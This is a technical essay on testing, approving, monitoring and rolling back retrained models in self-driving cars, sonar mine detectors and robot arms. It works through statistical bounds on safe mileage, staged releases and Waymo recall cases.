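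A library of past failures also becomes a less reliable test the more it is used. Suppose it holds 200 failures, and the engineers train 20 candidates that would each solve 70% of similar cases. Some will score higher on the library by luck, and the best of the 20 will score about 76% on average. If the engineers choose that candidate and report its score, they overstate its performance by about six percentage points. The overstatement grows if they study the remaining failures and adjust the training until those pass too. After a few months, a perfect score may show only that the team has fitted its models to those 200 cases.

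Withholding part of the library from the engineers limits the problem. They can use the open part every day, while somebody else runs the closed part once, on the model the engineers propose to release. Cases that enter the training data also have to be removed from the library, or at least marked, because a detector trained on a picture of a mine will probably find that mine.

When several models work together on a machine, replacing one can make another perform worse. A planner tuned to a detector that reports pedestrians late may brake too sharply once the detector reports them early. *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems* (2026) studies which tests of the whole system to rerun after such a replacement. Its experiments create realistic replacements by retraining modules from different random starting values, the same change that caused new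 errors in 5.2% of cases for Yan and colleagues.

### Log replay

In log replay, engineers run a complete recording through the new model in the order it was recorded. This can check things that tests on single images can't, such as whether a detector keeps track of a pedestrian who passes behind a van, or whether the model runs fast enough. They should first replay the recording through the old model and check that its outputs match those in the log. If they don't match, the replay software behaves differently from the machine, and any comparison with the new model is doubtful.

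Replaying old logs is a nearly exact test for a sonar detector that only marks images, because the detector's scores don't affect the echoes. Replay is unreliable for a model that decides how the machine moves, because different movements would have changed what the sensors recorded.

Suppose a car drives at 15 metres a second towards a cyclist. In the recording, version 1 waits one second and then brakes at 3 metres per second squared. Version 2 would brake at once. Two seconds into the clip, the car under version 2 would be 4.5 metres further back than the recorded car and going 3 metres a second slower. But the recording shows the view from the recorded car's position, so version 2 receives images in which the cyclist is too close, as if the car had not responded to its braking. It may then command an emergency stop that would not have been needed on the road.

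The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If version 2 fails to brake, the recorded car still slows down, and the clip ends without a collision. Other people's reactions are also fixed, so a cyclist who moved aside because version 1 slowed down will move aside whatever version 2 does. A recording with an intervention has the same limitation, because after the takeover it shows only what followed from the person's actions.

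Engineers can replay logs to compare the first decisions of the old and new models, and stop scoring once the planned paths differ by more than, say, half a metre. To compare later decisions, they need a test environment that reacts to what each model does.

One solution is to replay the start of a recording and then let the model take over. *Sim2Val* (2025) took events from road tests of a driving model, replayed two seconds of each log and then let the model drive for eight seconds in simulation. *RoboRecover* (2026) replayed recorded movements on simulated robots until a task had gone partly wrong, then let the policy take over. Every policy it tested did worse from these points than from a clean start, although the task and the definition of success were the same. A team that always resets the scene before testing will therefore overestimate how well its policy copes with its own mistakes.

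### Closed-loop simulation

In closed-loop simulation, the model's actions change what its simulated sensors receive next. If the retrained model doesn't brake for a cyclist, the simulated car hits them. Engineers can repeat the same scene at different speeds or in different light, and test situations that are too dangerous to stage.

All this depends on how closely the simulation matches reality. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, 2025) tested the match on a small vehicle with a camera and lidar, driving indoors among real obstacles. It compared pure simulation, a real vehicle linked to a simulation, a mixture of real and simulated surroundings, and fully real tests. It checked whether the vehicle responds to commands as the simulation predicts, whether the sensor data look the same, and whether the resulting driving is the same.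 Results from a small indoor vehicle aren't evidence about a car at 70 miles an hour, but checking these separately is useful because a simulator can get the physics right and still draw unrealistic pedestrians.

The *Sim2Val* experiment compared each ten-second simulation of a full-size car with the log of the real event, measuring how well the car kept to the centre of its lane and how far it ended up from the nearest other road user. The simulated and real results were highly correlated. The events were ordinary ones such as junctions, bends and stops, so we can't infer from this how well the simulation reproduces a near-collision.

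A correlation can also make a limited number of real tests go further. If F is a real score and G a simulated one, the team can estimate the average real score as

F̄(real events) − β × [Ḡ(same events) − Ḡ(all simulated events)]

The bar means an average, and β is a number fitted to the data. If the simulations show that the real events were easier than usual, the formula lowers the real score to compensate. At best, this multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation. In separate experiments with the nuPlan driving benchmark, *Sim2Val* reports a ρ² between an overall driving score and a set of related measurements of 0.568 at intersections and 0.515 near long vehicles. With a ρ² of 0.568, 100 real events could give an estimate as precise as about 230 would without the correction.

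High correlation doesn't mean agreement, though. A simulator in which every car drives 20 centimetres closer to the centre of the lane than in reality would still correlate perfectly. Retraining can also change how closely simulated results match real ones. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a review of the field, warns that after an update, earlier evidence of a good match may still support some claims, while others need new measurements. For example, version 1 may rely on the outlines of objects, which the simulator draws well, while version 2 relies on surface texture, which it draws badly. The review calls for methods to work out which comparisons a team must repeat, so that it doesn't simply repeat all of them or none.

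Even a good simulator needs a correct checker, the small program that decides whether a robot's simulated attempt succeeded. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026) rescored the same simulated attempts with more carefully verified checkers, and the verdicts changed on all three benchmarks and for nearly every policy. In one group of eight tasks, seven lost successes and one gained them, and an average over the tasks would hide both kinds of error. Rescoring also brought one policy close to the leading one. Since the changes were concentrated in a few tasks, an update that happens to suit a lenient checker could look like an improvement.

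### Closed-course and sea trials

A car company can test version 2 on a closed course, where engineers pull a dummy pedestrian across the road. The sonar team can test with its dummy mines. These trials use the real sensors and onboard computer, and for the sonar, real water, so they can reveal problems that a simulator leaves out.

At sea, both versions of the detector can process the same echoes, which gives a paired comparison from a single mission. A driving model needs a separate run for each version, and the weather or the other drivers on the road may differ between runs. Engineers should alternate the versions through the day instead of testing the old one in the morning and the new one in the afternoon.

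A trial uses only a small number of targets, which limits the problems it can reveal. If the team lays 20 dummies on flat sand because they are easy to recover there, none will be half buried, and the trial will miss the regression in the 10,000-contact example. Operational testers made a related criticism of the Navy's Knifefish trials.

Robot arms' results also vary from one attempt to the next, which complicates the comparison. If a policy succeeds on 80% of attempts at every task and engineers run it twice on the same 100 tasks, an average of 16 tasks will succeed the first time and fail the second. The policy therefore has an NFR of 16% when compared with itself. About 16 of the 20 original failures will also seem to have been fixed. Teams therefore need several attempts at each task with both versions. *No Universal Signal* cites a similar argument by Cacioli, who considers repeated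 sampling more reliable than a flip rate from single runs of a language model. Teams can also compare the old policy with itself to see how much of the measured NFR is due to chance.

### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the new model runs on the actual onboard computer while the old model stays in control. This tests the new model in the current season and on current roads, in far more places than any trial could cover. Ullrich and colleagues describe how Tesla runs new networks this way in customers' cars, using more than 200 triggers to detect signs of error, such as jumps in another vehicle's estimated position or speed.

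Shadow mode doesn't supply the correct answers. It mainly produces a list of cases where the two versions disagree, and people or later recordings have to settle which version was right. If the sonar team had run version 2 in shadow mode over the 10,000 contacts, the versions would have disagreed on 500. A reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each would need just over four hours, and would find the 200 regressions if she classified all 500 correctly. She would not see the other 200 errors, because both versions make them and so would not disagree.

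Shadow mode has the same problem as log replay. The old model chooses the route and the speed, so the new one is never tested on the results of its own decisions. It might plan to pull out in front of a bus a hundred times without anyone seeing what the bus driver would do. A team therefore needs an additional argument for moving from shadow mode to real control, and Ullrich and colleagues note that Tesla hasn't published one.

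### Operators who are used to the old model

People who work with a model learn when to trust it. A new version can make those habits unreliable, even if it makes fewer mistakes. Suppose an operator reviews 1,000 contacts, 800 on sand and 200 on ripples. She has learned that version 1 is reliable on sand, so she accepts its answers there. On ripples she ignores it and classifies the contacts herself, getting 95% right.

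| | Right on sand | Right on ripples | Model alone | Operator and model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 792 of 800 | 120 of 200 | 91.2% | 98.2% |
| Version 2 | 768 of 800 | 190 of 200 | 95.8% | 95.8% |

Version 2 is much better overall, but slightly worse on sand, where nobody is checking it. If the operator doesn't change how she uses the model, the errors in their combined work rise from 18 to 42. The improvement on ripples doesn't reduce that number, because she wasn't using the model there.

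Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied this effect in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* and call an update compatible if it fits what users have learned from the old version. Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* describes user studies on a platform called CAJA, in which people worked with an AI system over many cycles and learned where it made mistakes. At cycle 75, an update broke the pattern they had learned, and person and system together performed worse. In separate tests on three high-stakes classification tasks, Bansal and colleagues found that existing training methods didn't produce compatible updates. Their method penalises new errors during training, as focal distillation did a year later, and lets developers choose how much accuracy to give up for compatibility.

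The experiment used an artificial setting, and people may well adapt to a new version if they get enough feedback. A sonar operator often gets very little feedback, because nobody dives to check most of the contacts she dismisses. Later research has done little to show how trained operators would react. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adjusted updates to individual users and often achieved a better balance between compatibility and accuracy, but it tested this on datasets, where some of the "users" were groups of records with labels such as "husband" and "own child". There seems to be no public experiment in which mine-hunting operators or remote assistants worked with a model before and after an update.

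Software can have outdated habits too. In *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026), a coordinating program records which tasks the robot's policy fails at and uses other methods for them. After an update, the old records could keep it from using the policy for tasks the new version can do. The researchers therefore mark these records as possibly outdated so that the program can test the skill again. The equivalent for human operators is a short list of what has got better and worse, followed by practice on recorded cases. Until someone has tested operators with version 2, the sonar team could also have them check a sample of the contacts they would normally accept.

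### What the approver should see at the release gate

Before release, a new version has to pass tests and get human approval, which together are called the release gate. In some research systems, a program makes the decision instead. *SEES* (2026), which retrains robot policies on tasks they often fail, compares the old policy with four saved stages of the new one. It runs each 25 times per task from matched starting positions and adopts the stage with the largest gain in average success.

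An average can rise while one task gets worse. If success on one task drops from 80% to 40% and on another rises from 30% to 80%, the mean goes up by five points. The best of the four stages may also score higher than the old policy by chance. Even if retraining had changed nothing, at least one stage would beat the old policy about three times in four. *SEES* evaluates complete jobs afterwards, including some that it keeps out of training and selection, but it doesn't use these results to decide whether to deploy the new policy.

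The gate in *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators* tests individual skills instead of the whole task. The coordinating program can try another method when an attempt fails, so the robot might complete the task even with a bad policy. The gate also retests the skills that earlier updates added, and keeps the old policy if the candidate falls short in either test. It can reject a candidate early but can adopt one only at the end of the test period, which is sensible when a wrong approval does more harm than a delay.

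A human approver needs the same detail in a form that takes minutes to read. For a new candidate, the sonar team's summary might look like this:

| Seabed | Mines tested | Version 1 found | Candidate found | Newly found | Newly missed | Plausible detection rate for candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat sand | 400 | 376 | 380 | 10 | 6 | 92–97% |
| Ripples | 200 | 120 | 164 | 50 | 6 | 76–87% |
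| Weed-covered rock | 20 | 12 | 15 | 4 | 1 | 53–89% |
| Mud | 0 | – | – | – | – | Unknown |

The overall detection rate rises from 82% to 90%. Breaking it down by seabed, as the table does, shows that most of the gain comes from ripples and that the result for weed-covered rock is based on 20 mines. A second table should give false alarms for the same seabeds, since a detector can find more mines by reporting more objects.

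The approver should also see the images of all 13 newly missed mines. If a candidate newly misses hundreds, the approver should see the worst cases. Six misses on sand may be acceptable if they have nothing in common. If all six are the same kind of mine, the candidate has a specific fault, and the approver should send it back even though it finds four more mines on sand than version 1. Someone other than the engineer who trained the candidate should choose which cases to show.

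The summary should list how many candidates the engineers tried and how often they have used each test set, because both affect how far to trust the scores. Xu and colleagues recommend a version tree that links each saved model to the data behind it, so that engineers can trace a loss of performance to the recordings they added or removed. The approver needs to know that the test data stayed out of training, but doesn't need to read the whole tree. Results from simulation and shadow mode should appear separately from results at sea, because they support different claims. According to Ullrich and colleagues, Waymo treats its pre-deployment results as predictions and checks them against what happens on the road.

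The row for mud is easy to leave out because it has no results. But version 1 may have worked well on mud for years, and nobody knows whether the candidate still does. The approver could ask for old recordings from muddy areas and run both versions on them, or approve the candidate only for sand and ripples and keep version 1 for use elsewhere. If the vehicle can't tell which seabed it is over, the second option depends on the mission operator loading the right version before each dive.

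## How much operating experience a new version needs

Tests before release can measure errors that occur once in a hundred or a thousand cases. Traffic deaths are far rarer, at about one for every 92 million miles driven on US roads in 2013. To find out whether a new version is that safe, developers have to rely partly on its record in service, which is very short at first.

### The bound from zero events

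Suppose a version has the same small chance λ of a fatal crash in every mile, and the miles are independent of one another. The chance that it drives n miles without a fatal crash is

(1 − λ)ⁿ ≈ e^(−λn)

When λn = 3, this chance is about 5%. If the cars complete n miles without a fatal crash, either the rate is below 3/n or something has happened that had at most a 5% chance of happening. Statisticians say that the rate is below 3/n at 95% confidence. The same rule works for other units. If the sonar team's vehicle returns safely from 60 missions, the team can put the loss rate below about one in 20.

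In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to match the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles:

n = 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to drive the required distance. This is a minimum, because a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Measuring more frequent events takes less driving, 3.9 million miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes.

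Two of the four assumptions behind the bound are that the rate is constant and that conditions stay the same. A version may be very safe by day and dangerous in rain at night, but the bound covers only the average rate over the miles it drove. Driving in a Phoenix summer also gives little evidence of how safe the version will be in a Boston winter.

The third assumption is that failures are independent. If a flooded underpass traps four cars whenever it traps one, the bound on the number of trapped cars is four times weaker. Salako and Zhao (2022) study how much confidence remains when test runs may affect one another in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*. The last assumption is that the software stays the same, which a retraining loop violates every time it releases a new version.

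### Six weeks of driving

If a fleet drives 2 million miles a week and replaces its software every six weeks, each version runs for 12 million miles. If no injuries or deaths occur in that distance, we can rule out only rates above about one per 4 million miles for each. That would be good evidence about injuries, which human drivers cause or suffer about once every 1.3 million miles. But the highest death rate not ruled out would still be 23 times the human rate.

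Waymo now drives more than that. Its cars had covered 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026 and were adding about 50 million a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). That is about 3.85 million miles a week.

| Time in service without an event | Miles at 2 million a week | Rules out rates above one in | Miles at 3.85 million a week | Rules out rates above one in |
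|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 2 million | 0.7 million | 3.85 million | 1.3 million |
| 6 weeks | 12 million | 4 million | 23 million | 7.7 million |
| 26 weeks | 52 million | 17 million | 100 million | 33 million |
| 52 weeks | 104 million | 35 million | 200 million | 67 million |

Even at Waymo's rate, one unchanged version would have to drive for over 16 months without a death to reach 275 million miles. The table also assumes that every car runs the new version from the first day, but in a staged release, only some cars run it at first.

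### Comparing the new version with the old

Developers often ask a more modest question, which is whether the new version is worse than the old one. Suppose the old version has one injury crash per million miles and the new one has 1.5. The team wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the rise (the test's power). Each version then has to drive

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (λ₁ + λ₂) / (λ₂ − λ₁)²

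where λ₁ and λ₂ are the two rates, and 1.645 and 0.842 are the values from the normal distribution for 5% and 80%. With rates of 1 and 1.5 per million miles, the answer is 62 million miles on each version. In that distance the old version would have about 62 crashes and the new one about 93. The difference of 31 has to stand out against chance variation, which has a standard deviation of about 12.

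At 3.85 million miles a week, the new version would need 16 weeks. If the old version's record is long enough that its rate is practically known, the new version needs only 37 million miles, or about ten weeks. But this compares driving from different seasons and perhaps different cities. Running each version on half the fleet at the same time removes that problem but takes 32 weeks.

A team that compares the versions after only six weeks on each has a 45% chance of detecting the 50% rise. If it finds "no significant difference", it has learned little, because a version with that rise would produce the same result more than half the time.

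### Whether the old version's record counts

If operating experience is counted from zero for each version, a fleet that updates often can never accumulate much evidence about its current software. Some safety engineers accept this. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires that testing use the same software version the reliability claim covers. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, allows past use as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions.

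Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, think this rule throws away useful information. They accept that a small change can drastically reduce reliability, but consider this rare. The old version's record is therefore still relevant, though somewhat less so, and it is hard to say how much less.

They use conservative Bayesian inference (CBI). Ordinary Bayesian inference starts from a full probability distribution for the unknown failure rate and updates it with the evidence. Few people can justify every detail of such a distribution, and convenient guesses can make the result too optimistic. In CBI, the assessor specifies only a few beliefs that they can defend. The result is the lowest confidence given by any distribution that fits those beliefs.

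Suppose engineers are 90% sure, before a single version drives on the road, that its death rate is at most a hundredth of the human rate. In the worst case, the other 10% of the probability is on a rate just above the human rate, because a bad version is hardest to detect there. The odds that the version is better than human drivers start at 9 to 1, and n miles without a death multiply them by about e^((p − ε)n), where p is the human death rate per mile and ε is a hundredth of it. To reach 95%, or 19 to 1, the version has to drive 69 million miles without a death instead of 275 million.

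The required mileage depends mostly on the engineers' prior belief. If they start at 80% instead of 90%, they need 144 million miles, and at 50% they need 273 million. If they start at 95%, they need none. An assessor should therefore examine the grounds for the 90% as closely as the driving record.

### A worked example

To use the old version's miles, the team has to state what it believes about the change. Salako and colleagues work through cases with these beliefs:

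- The team is 90% sure of each version separately that its rate is at most one death in 10 billion miles.
- It is 95% sure that the new version is no worse than the old one. This figure should come from how often similar updates have made things worse.

The target is one death in 100 million miles, close to the human rate. If neither version has had a fatal crash, their formula gives the confidence that the new version meets the target as G / (G + B), where, to a close approximation,

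G = 0.85 × e^(−ε(n_old + n_new))

B = 0.05 × e^(−p × n_new) + 0.05 × e^(−p(n_old + n_new))

Here p is now the target rate and ε is a hundredth of it. G stands for the case in which both versions are good. The first term of B stands for an excellent old version followed by a bad new one, and miles driven by the old version don't reduce it. The second term stands for two bad versions. It shrinks as the old version's miles accumulate, because a bad old version would probably have killed someone in that distance.

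| Old version's miles without a death | New version's miles without a death | Minimum confidence in the new version |
|---|---|---|
| 200 million | 0 | 93.6% |
| 200 million | 23 million | 94.9% |
| 200 million | 26 million | 95.0% |
| 460 million | 0 | 94.1% |
| 7.55 billion | 0 | 88.9% |

If the team ignored the old version's miles, it would need about 75 million miles to reach 95%. Using 200 million miles from the old version reduces that to 26 million, which Waymo's fleet would drive in seven weeks instead of 20. The reduction depends on assumptions that the team has written down and others can dispute.

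But old miles alone can raise the confidence only to 94.1%, which it reaches at 460 million miles, so getting to 95% requires some new driving. More old miles than that lower the confidence. After billions of miles without a death, an almost perfect old version fits the record better than one that merely met its goal, and under the stated beliefs the almost perfect version can be the one with a bad successor. A team that finds this combination absurd has to add a belief that excludes it and justify that belief.

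*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies the method to a car that moves from winter to summer driving with the same software. In its example, 1,000 old scenarios without a failure replace about 120 new ones. The paper leaves software updates to future work, so this ratio doesn't apply to a retrained model.

### When the update brings a new kind of fault

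Suppose the old version always waited behind a stopped lorry, and the new one has learned to cross the centre line and pass it. The old version's 200 million miles don't include this manoeuvre, so they provide no evidence that the new version does it safely. This danger enters the formula only through the 5% doubt about the update. If the team bases that 5% on small retraining runs, the figure doesn't apply to an update that changes how the car behaves.

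Accounting for this doubt can remove the whole benefit of counting the old version's miles. If the team is 80% rather than 95% confident that the new version is no worse, the conservative calculation with 200 million old miles requires 89 million new ones, more than the 75 million required if the team ignored the old version.

Even a small doubt about a very low risk estimate can also account for most of the overall risk. In an example from Strigini (2025), people are 90% sure that a system has a one in 10 million chance of a mishap per mission. If the chance would otherwise be one in 100, the overall chance is about one in 1,000, and nearly all of it comes from the 10% doubt. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX as a case where the assessment before service was badly wrong. The MAX was an update of an aircraft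 with decades of service, and flight-control software added in the update contributed to two fatal crashes.

The team can reduce the problem by counting the new manoeuvre separately. If the cars pass a stopped lorry once every 1,000 miles, they would make about 23,000 passes in six weeks at Waymo's rate. If none of those passes causes a collision, the team can infer that the collision rate is below about one in 7,700 passes, regardless of the old version's record. This works only for new behaviour the team knows about, so it doesn't detect unexpected regressions.

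### Confidence for the next few weeks

A version that will be in service for six weeks needs evidence covering only those six weeks, not a lifetime. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, ask how likely a system is to get through a limited future period without a mishap. An earlier paper on aviation, *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014), proposes first establishing enough confidence in a new type of aircraft to fly a small fleet for six months, then using those six months as evidence for the next six.

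The calculation starts with the probability that the system has no fault that could cause a mishap. It then assumes the worst-case failure rate if such a fault exists. The result depends on how far the system has already gone without a mishap, compared with how far it still has to go.

| Future operation, compared with past operation | Prior confidence needed for a 95% chance of no mishap |
|---|---|
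| One-fifth as much | 50% |
| The same amount | 82% |
| Five times as much | 92% |
| 100 times as much | 95% |

After 12 million miles without a mishap, a team that was 82% sure at the start can be 95% sure of the next 12 million. To be 95% sure of the next 1.2 billion, it has to be 95% sure before it starts, and the driving adds almost no confidence. A growing fleet also covers those future miles sooner. Suppose a team can be confident about the next five times its fleet's past mileage. If the fleet grows steadily from zero, it will drive those miles in only 1.45 times the period it has already been operating.

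The drawback for a retraining loop is that the mileage count restarts at zero with each release, unless the team can justify counting the old version's miles toward the new one. During the first miles of every release, the team therefore has only its prior confidence to rely on.

Bishop and colleagues also don't expect anyone to have much confidence that a car for public roads has no such faults. They substitute a very low accident rate, which has nearly the same effect for a short time. In their example, driving a test fleet a million kilometres at one accident per 100 million kilometres adds about a 1% risk of an accident. At that rate, Waymo's fleet would add about 6% in a week, so this substitute suits small trials better than a large robotaxi service.

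### Near misses and rule violations

Because crashes are rare, developers also count more frequent events that might predict them, such as near misses, hard braking and traffic violations. These are called surrogate safety measures. Under the formula for comparing two versions, the same percentage change takes less driving to detect when the event is more frequent. The same test as before would detect a 50% rise over these distances. The near-miss rate is invented, and the other rates are for human drivers, from the RAND report.

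| Event | Rate per million miles | Miles needed on each version |
|---|---|---|
| Near miss | 100 | 0.62 million |
| Reported crash | 1.9 | 33 million |
| Reported injury | 0.77 | 80 million |
| Death | 0.0109 | 5.7 billion |

Waymo's fleet drives 620,000 miles in a little over a day and would take about 28 years to drive 5.7 billion. But a rise in near misses matters mainly if near misses predict injuries, and Bishop and colleagues describe the link between such indicators and actual safety as the major concern.

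A self-driving car's crash rate may not be a reliable guide to its rate of deaths. Human drivers have about 174 reported crashes for each death, but alcohol plays a part in about 41% of fatal crashes, according to Kalra and Paddock. Because a self-driving car can't be impaired by alcohol, there is little reason to expect the same ratio. They also describe an early comparison with human drivers, which suggested that Google's test cars might have fewer crashes with only property damage. The 1.3 million miles were too few for any conclusion about injuries or deaths.

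Takeovers by safety drivers are weaker evidence of safety. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and Flynn (2019) fitted statistical models to 51 months of takeovers in Waymo's road tests, during which the company kept updating the software. They concluded that such models could help plan tests. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) argues that extending the trend into the future is an unsuitable basis for safety claims. As with robot arms, the number of takeovers also depends on how readily people take over.

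Near misses are also hard to define. If a car brakes and nothing happens, the outcome doesn't show whether it needed to brake. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, explain that analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened if the car hadn't braked, and that the answer depends on how they model other road users. They also show that a log which records failures without their type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use it cautiously. For an emergency-braking monitor, such a log would record a needless stop and a missed hazard the same way, as a failure.

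An update can also change how hard braking and near misses relate to crashes. A version that brakes earlier may brake hard more often but crash less. If a version fails to detect a cyclist, it may pass within inches of her without logging a near miss, because the logged distances come from its own perception. Developers should therefore use the same offline model to measure near misses for the old and new versions.

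A company could check a surrogate against its own history by asking whether releases with more near misses also had more injuries. But if it expects five injuries per release, chance will usually produce anything from two to eight, which could hide a real link or suggest a false one. Until someone has established the link, near misses are better for raising an alarm than for declaring a version safe. If near misses double, the company has good reason to stop and investigate, but a drop may only mean that the car has become smoother in ordinary traffic. Rule violations deserve a response whether or not they predict injuries, because passing a stopped school bus is wrong even if no child is crossing.

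### The fleet's overall record

Waymo's total of 271.3 million miles comes from many software versions. A release that has been in service for six weeks would account for about 23 million of those miles, or less than a tenth. Suppose earlier versions had 0.2 injury crashes per million miles, and the newest one has twice that rate. The older versions would have had about 50 crashes in 248 million miles, and the new one about nine in 23 million. The overall rate would rise only from 0.20 to 0.22, still well below a human rate several times higher.

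El Español takes Waymo's latest figures as evidence that its advantage over human drivers doesn't shrink as the service grows. That supports a claim about Waymo's process, which has apparently produced a long series of acceptable releases. The team in the worked example needs a similar history to justify its 95% confidence that an update is no worse.

The history would have to be long, though. If a company had released 40 updates and none had made the cars less safe, the 3/n rule would put the share of harmful updates below 7.5%. Supporting a figure of 95% harmless would take 60 such updates. The company would also have to know that each update was harmless. At one injury crash per million miles, checking a single update for a 50% rise in injury crashes takes 62 million miles on each version.

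## How updates are released, watched and withdrawn

A company gets evidence about rare accidents only after it releases an update, so the release itself has to serve as a test. The company installs the new version on a few machines, compares them with the others, and keeps a way to stop them or return to the old version. Waymo's recall filings from 2025 and 2026 are an unusually detailed public record of updates that went wrong.

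### Staged release

In a staged release, a new version goes to a few machines first and to the rest only if nothing goes wrong. Suppose a robotaxi company has 1,000 cars that each drive 1,000 miles a week, and each stage lasts one week. The last two columns give the chance that a new fault occurs at least once during the stage.

| Stage | Cars with the new version | Miles | Fault every 100,000 miles | Fault every million miles |
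|---|---|---|---|---|
| First week | 10 | 10,000 | 10% | 1% |
| Second week | 100 | 100,000 | 63% | 10% |
| Third week | 500 | 500,000 | 99% | 39% |

If the company updated all the cars at once, the more frequent fault would occur about ten times in the first week. If it releases the update in stages, it will probably see the fault by the end of the second week, after one or two occurrences. The rarer fault has a 54% chance of not occurring in any of the three stages, in which case the company would have to find it after every car has the new version.

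These figures assume that the first cars drive in the same conditions as the rest. The company should pick the first cars at random within each city, so that both versions cover the same streets in the same weeks. The season matters too, because cars running a version that is released in stages in July will meet few school buses.

When a new version repairs a dangerous fault, staging the release leaves most cars with the fault until their turn comes. A team with a single underwater vehicle can't stage a release by machine, but it can stage it by task. The sonar team could use version 2 first in areas where a person reads every scan anyway, and only later where people rely on the detector.

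### Version records and signed updates

To compare versions, engineers need to know what each machine was running when an event occurred. A useful record covers the model, the surrounding code, the map, the settings and the operating domain in force. Engineers can identify the model file by its hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. Changing even one parameter changes the hash.

Suppose the sonar team installs version 2 on two vehicles on Monday, and on Tuesday one of them reports twice as many false alarms. If the team finds in its records that an operator lowered that vehicle's reporting threshold on Tuesday morning, the threshold change is a more likely cause than the model.

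Waymo used records of this kind to work out which cars had a school-bus fault, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Manufacturers file these reports with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. A recall is the formal process for reporting and repairing a safety defect. For a robotaxi, the repair can be a software update, and the cars may keep working until they get it.

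Updates usually travel over a network, so a machine also has to check where a file came from. A typical signed update works like this:

1. After the release board approves a version, the company computes its hash and signs it with a secret key.
2. The machine downloads the version into spare storage while the old one keeps running.
3. The machine checks the signature with a matching public key, recomputes the hash, and rejects the file if either check fails.
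4. Once it has stopped somewhere safe, the machine restarts with the new version. If the start-up checks fail, it restarts with the old one.

A valid signature shows that someone with the key approved the file, but not that the model drives well. An attacker could also send a genuine old release with a known weakness. Machines can prevent this by refusing any release with a lower number than the one they have. That rule would also block a legitimate rollback, so the company has to sign the old model again under a higher number.

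### Monitors and stopping rules

After an update is installed, monitors count chosen events for each version. Some track software crashes and late outputs. Others track the machine's behaviour, such as hard braking, requests for remote assistance and traffic violations. A car that fails to recognise a school bus's stop arm may not log the violation, so the company also needs offline models and reports from police, schools and passengers.

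A stopping rule, set before the release, defines which results will halt it. Without one, people who have spent weeks on a version can find reasons to keep releasing it while they wait for more data. One confirmed serious violation may be enough to halt a release, but for more common events the rule needs to specify how many.

Suppose the old version stops in a traffic lane without good reason once every 100,000 miles. In the second week of the imaginary release, the 100 cars with the new version should do this about once. If the rule is to halt the release at four such stops, there is about a 2% chance of halting a version that is no worse, and only a 57% chance of halting one that makes these stops four times as often. A lower limit would cause more false alarms, as with the sonar team's alarms, and false alarms add up when a company counts many things. With 20 independent monitors, each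 with a 2% false-alarm rate, about a third of harmless releases would be halted.

The first response should therefore be inexpensive. The company can leave the new version on the cars that already have it, stop installing it on others, and have an analyst examine the events. If the fault is real, the company can exclude some conditions from the operating domain, go back to the old version, or take the cars off the road.

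### When going back doesn't help

A hotfix is a change released outside the normal schedule to repair a particular fault. Engineers must find the cause, write the change and test it before releasing it. Rolling back to the previous version can be much faster because that version already exists and has a record in service.

Rolling back an update can still be unsafe. In a hypothetical case, version 5 fixes a fault that made cars run a red light about four times per million miles, but it also makes them pass a stopped school bus about once per million miles. Rolling back would prevent about one violation per million miles but reintroduce about four. The company might do better to keep version 5 and stop driving during school hours.

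The old version may also no longer work with the rest of the machine. It may be unable to read a new map format, or engineers may have since tuned the planner to the new detector. The company should therefore test going back to the old version before each release, and keep testing this as other parts change.

Rolling back to an earlier release doesn't fix a fault that the earlier release shares. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove in. Waymo told NHTSA in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the affected software dated back to March 2022, so an earlier release would probably have done the same. On the day of the incident, Waymo changed its maps and weather controls to keep cars away from fast roads at risk of flooding. Its Safety Board decided on a recall four days later, and the filing describes the restriction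 as an interim remedy while engineers developed a final one.

### The school-bus fault

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus when it flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm. Waymo's software had a feature for getting out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. As a result, the software sometimes treated a Waymo car that was waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and drove the car past the bus.

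| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Date of the release with the new prediction method |
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys it broadly |
| 22 September | First known event: a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then drives on |
| October | Engineers study a rise in such events and find the cause |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides on a hotfix |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the hotfix in stages on all affected cars |
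| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles |

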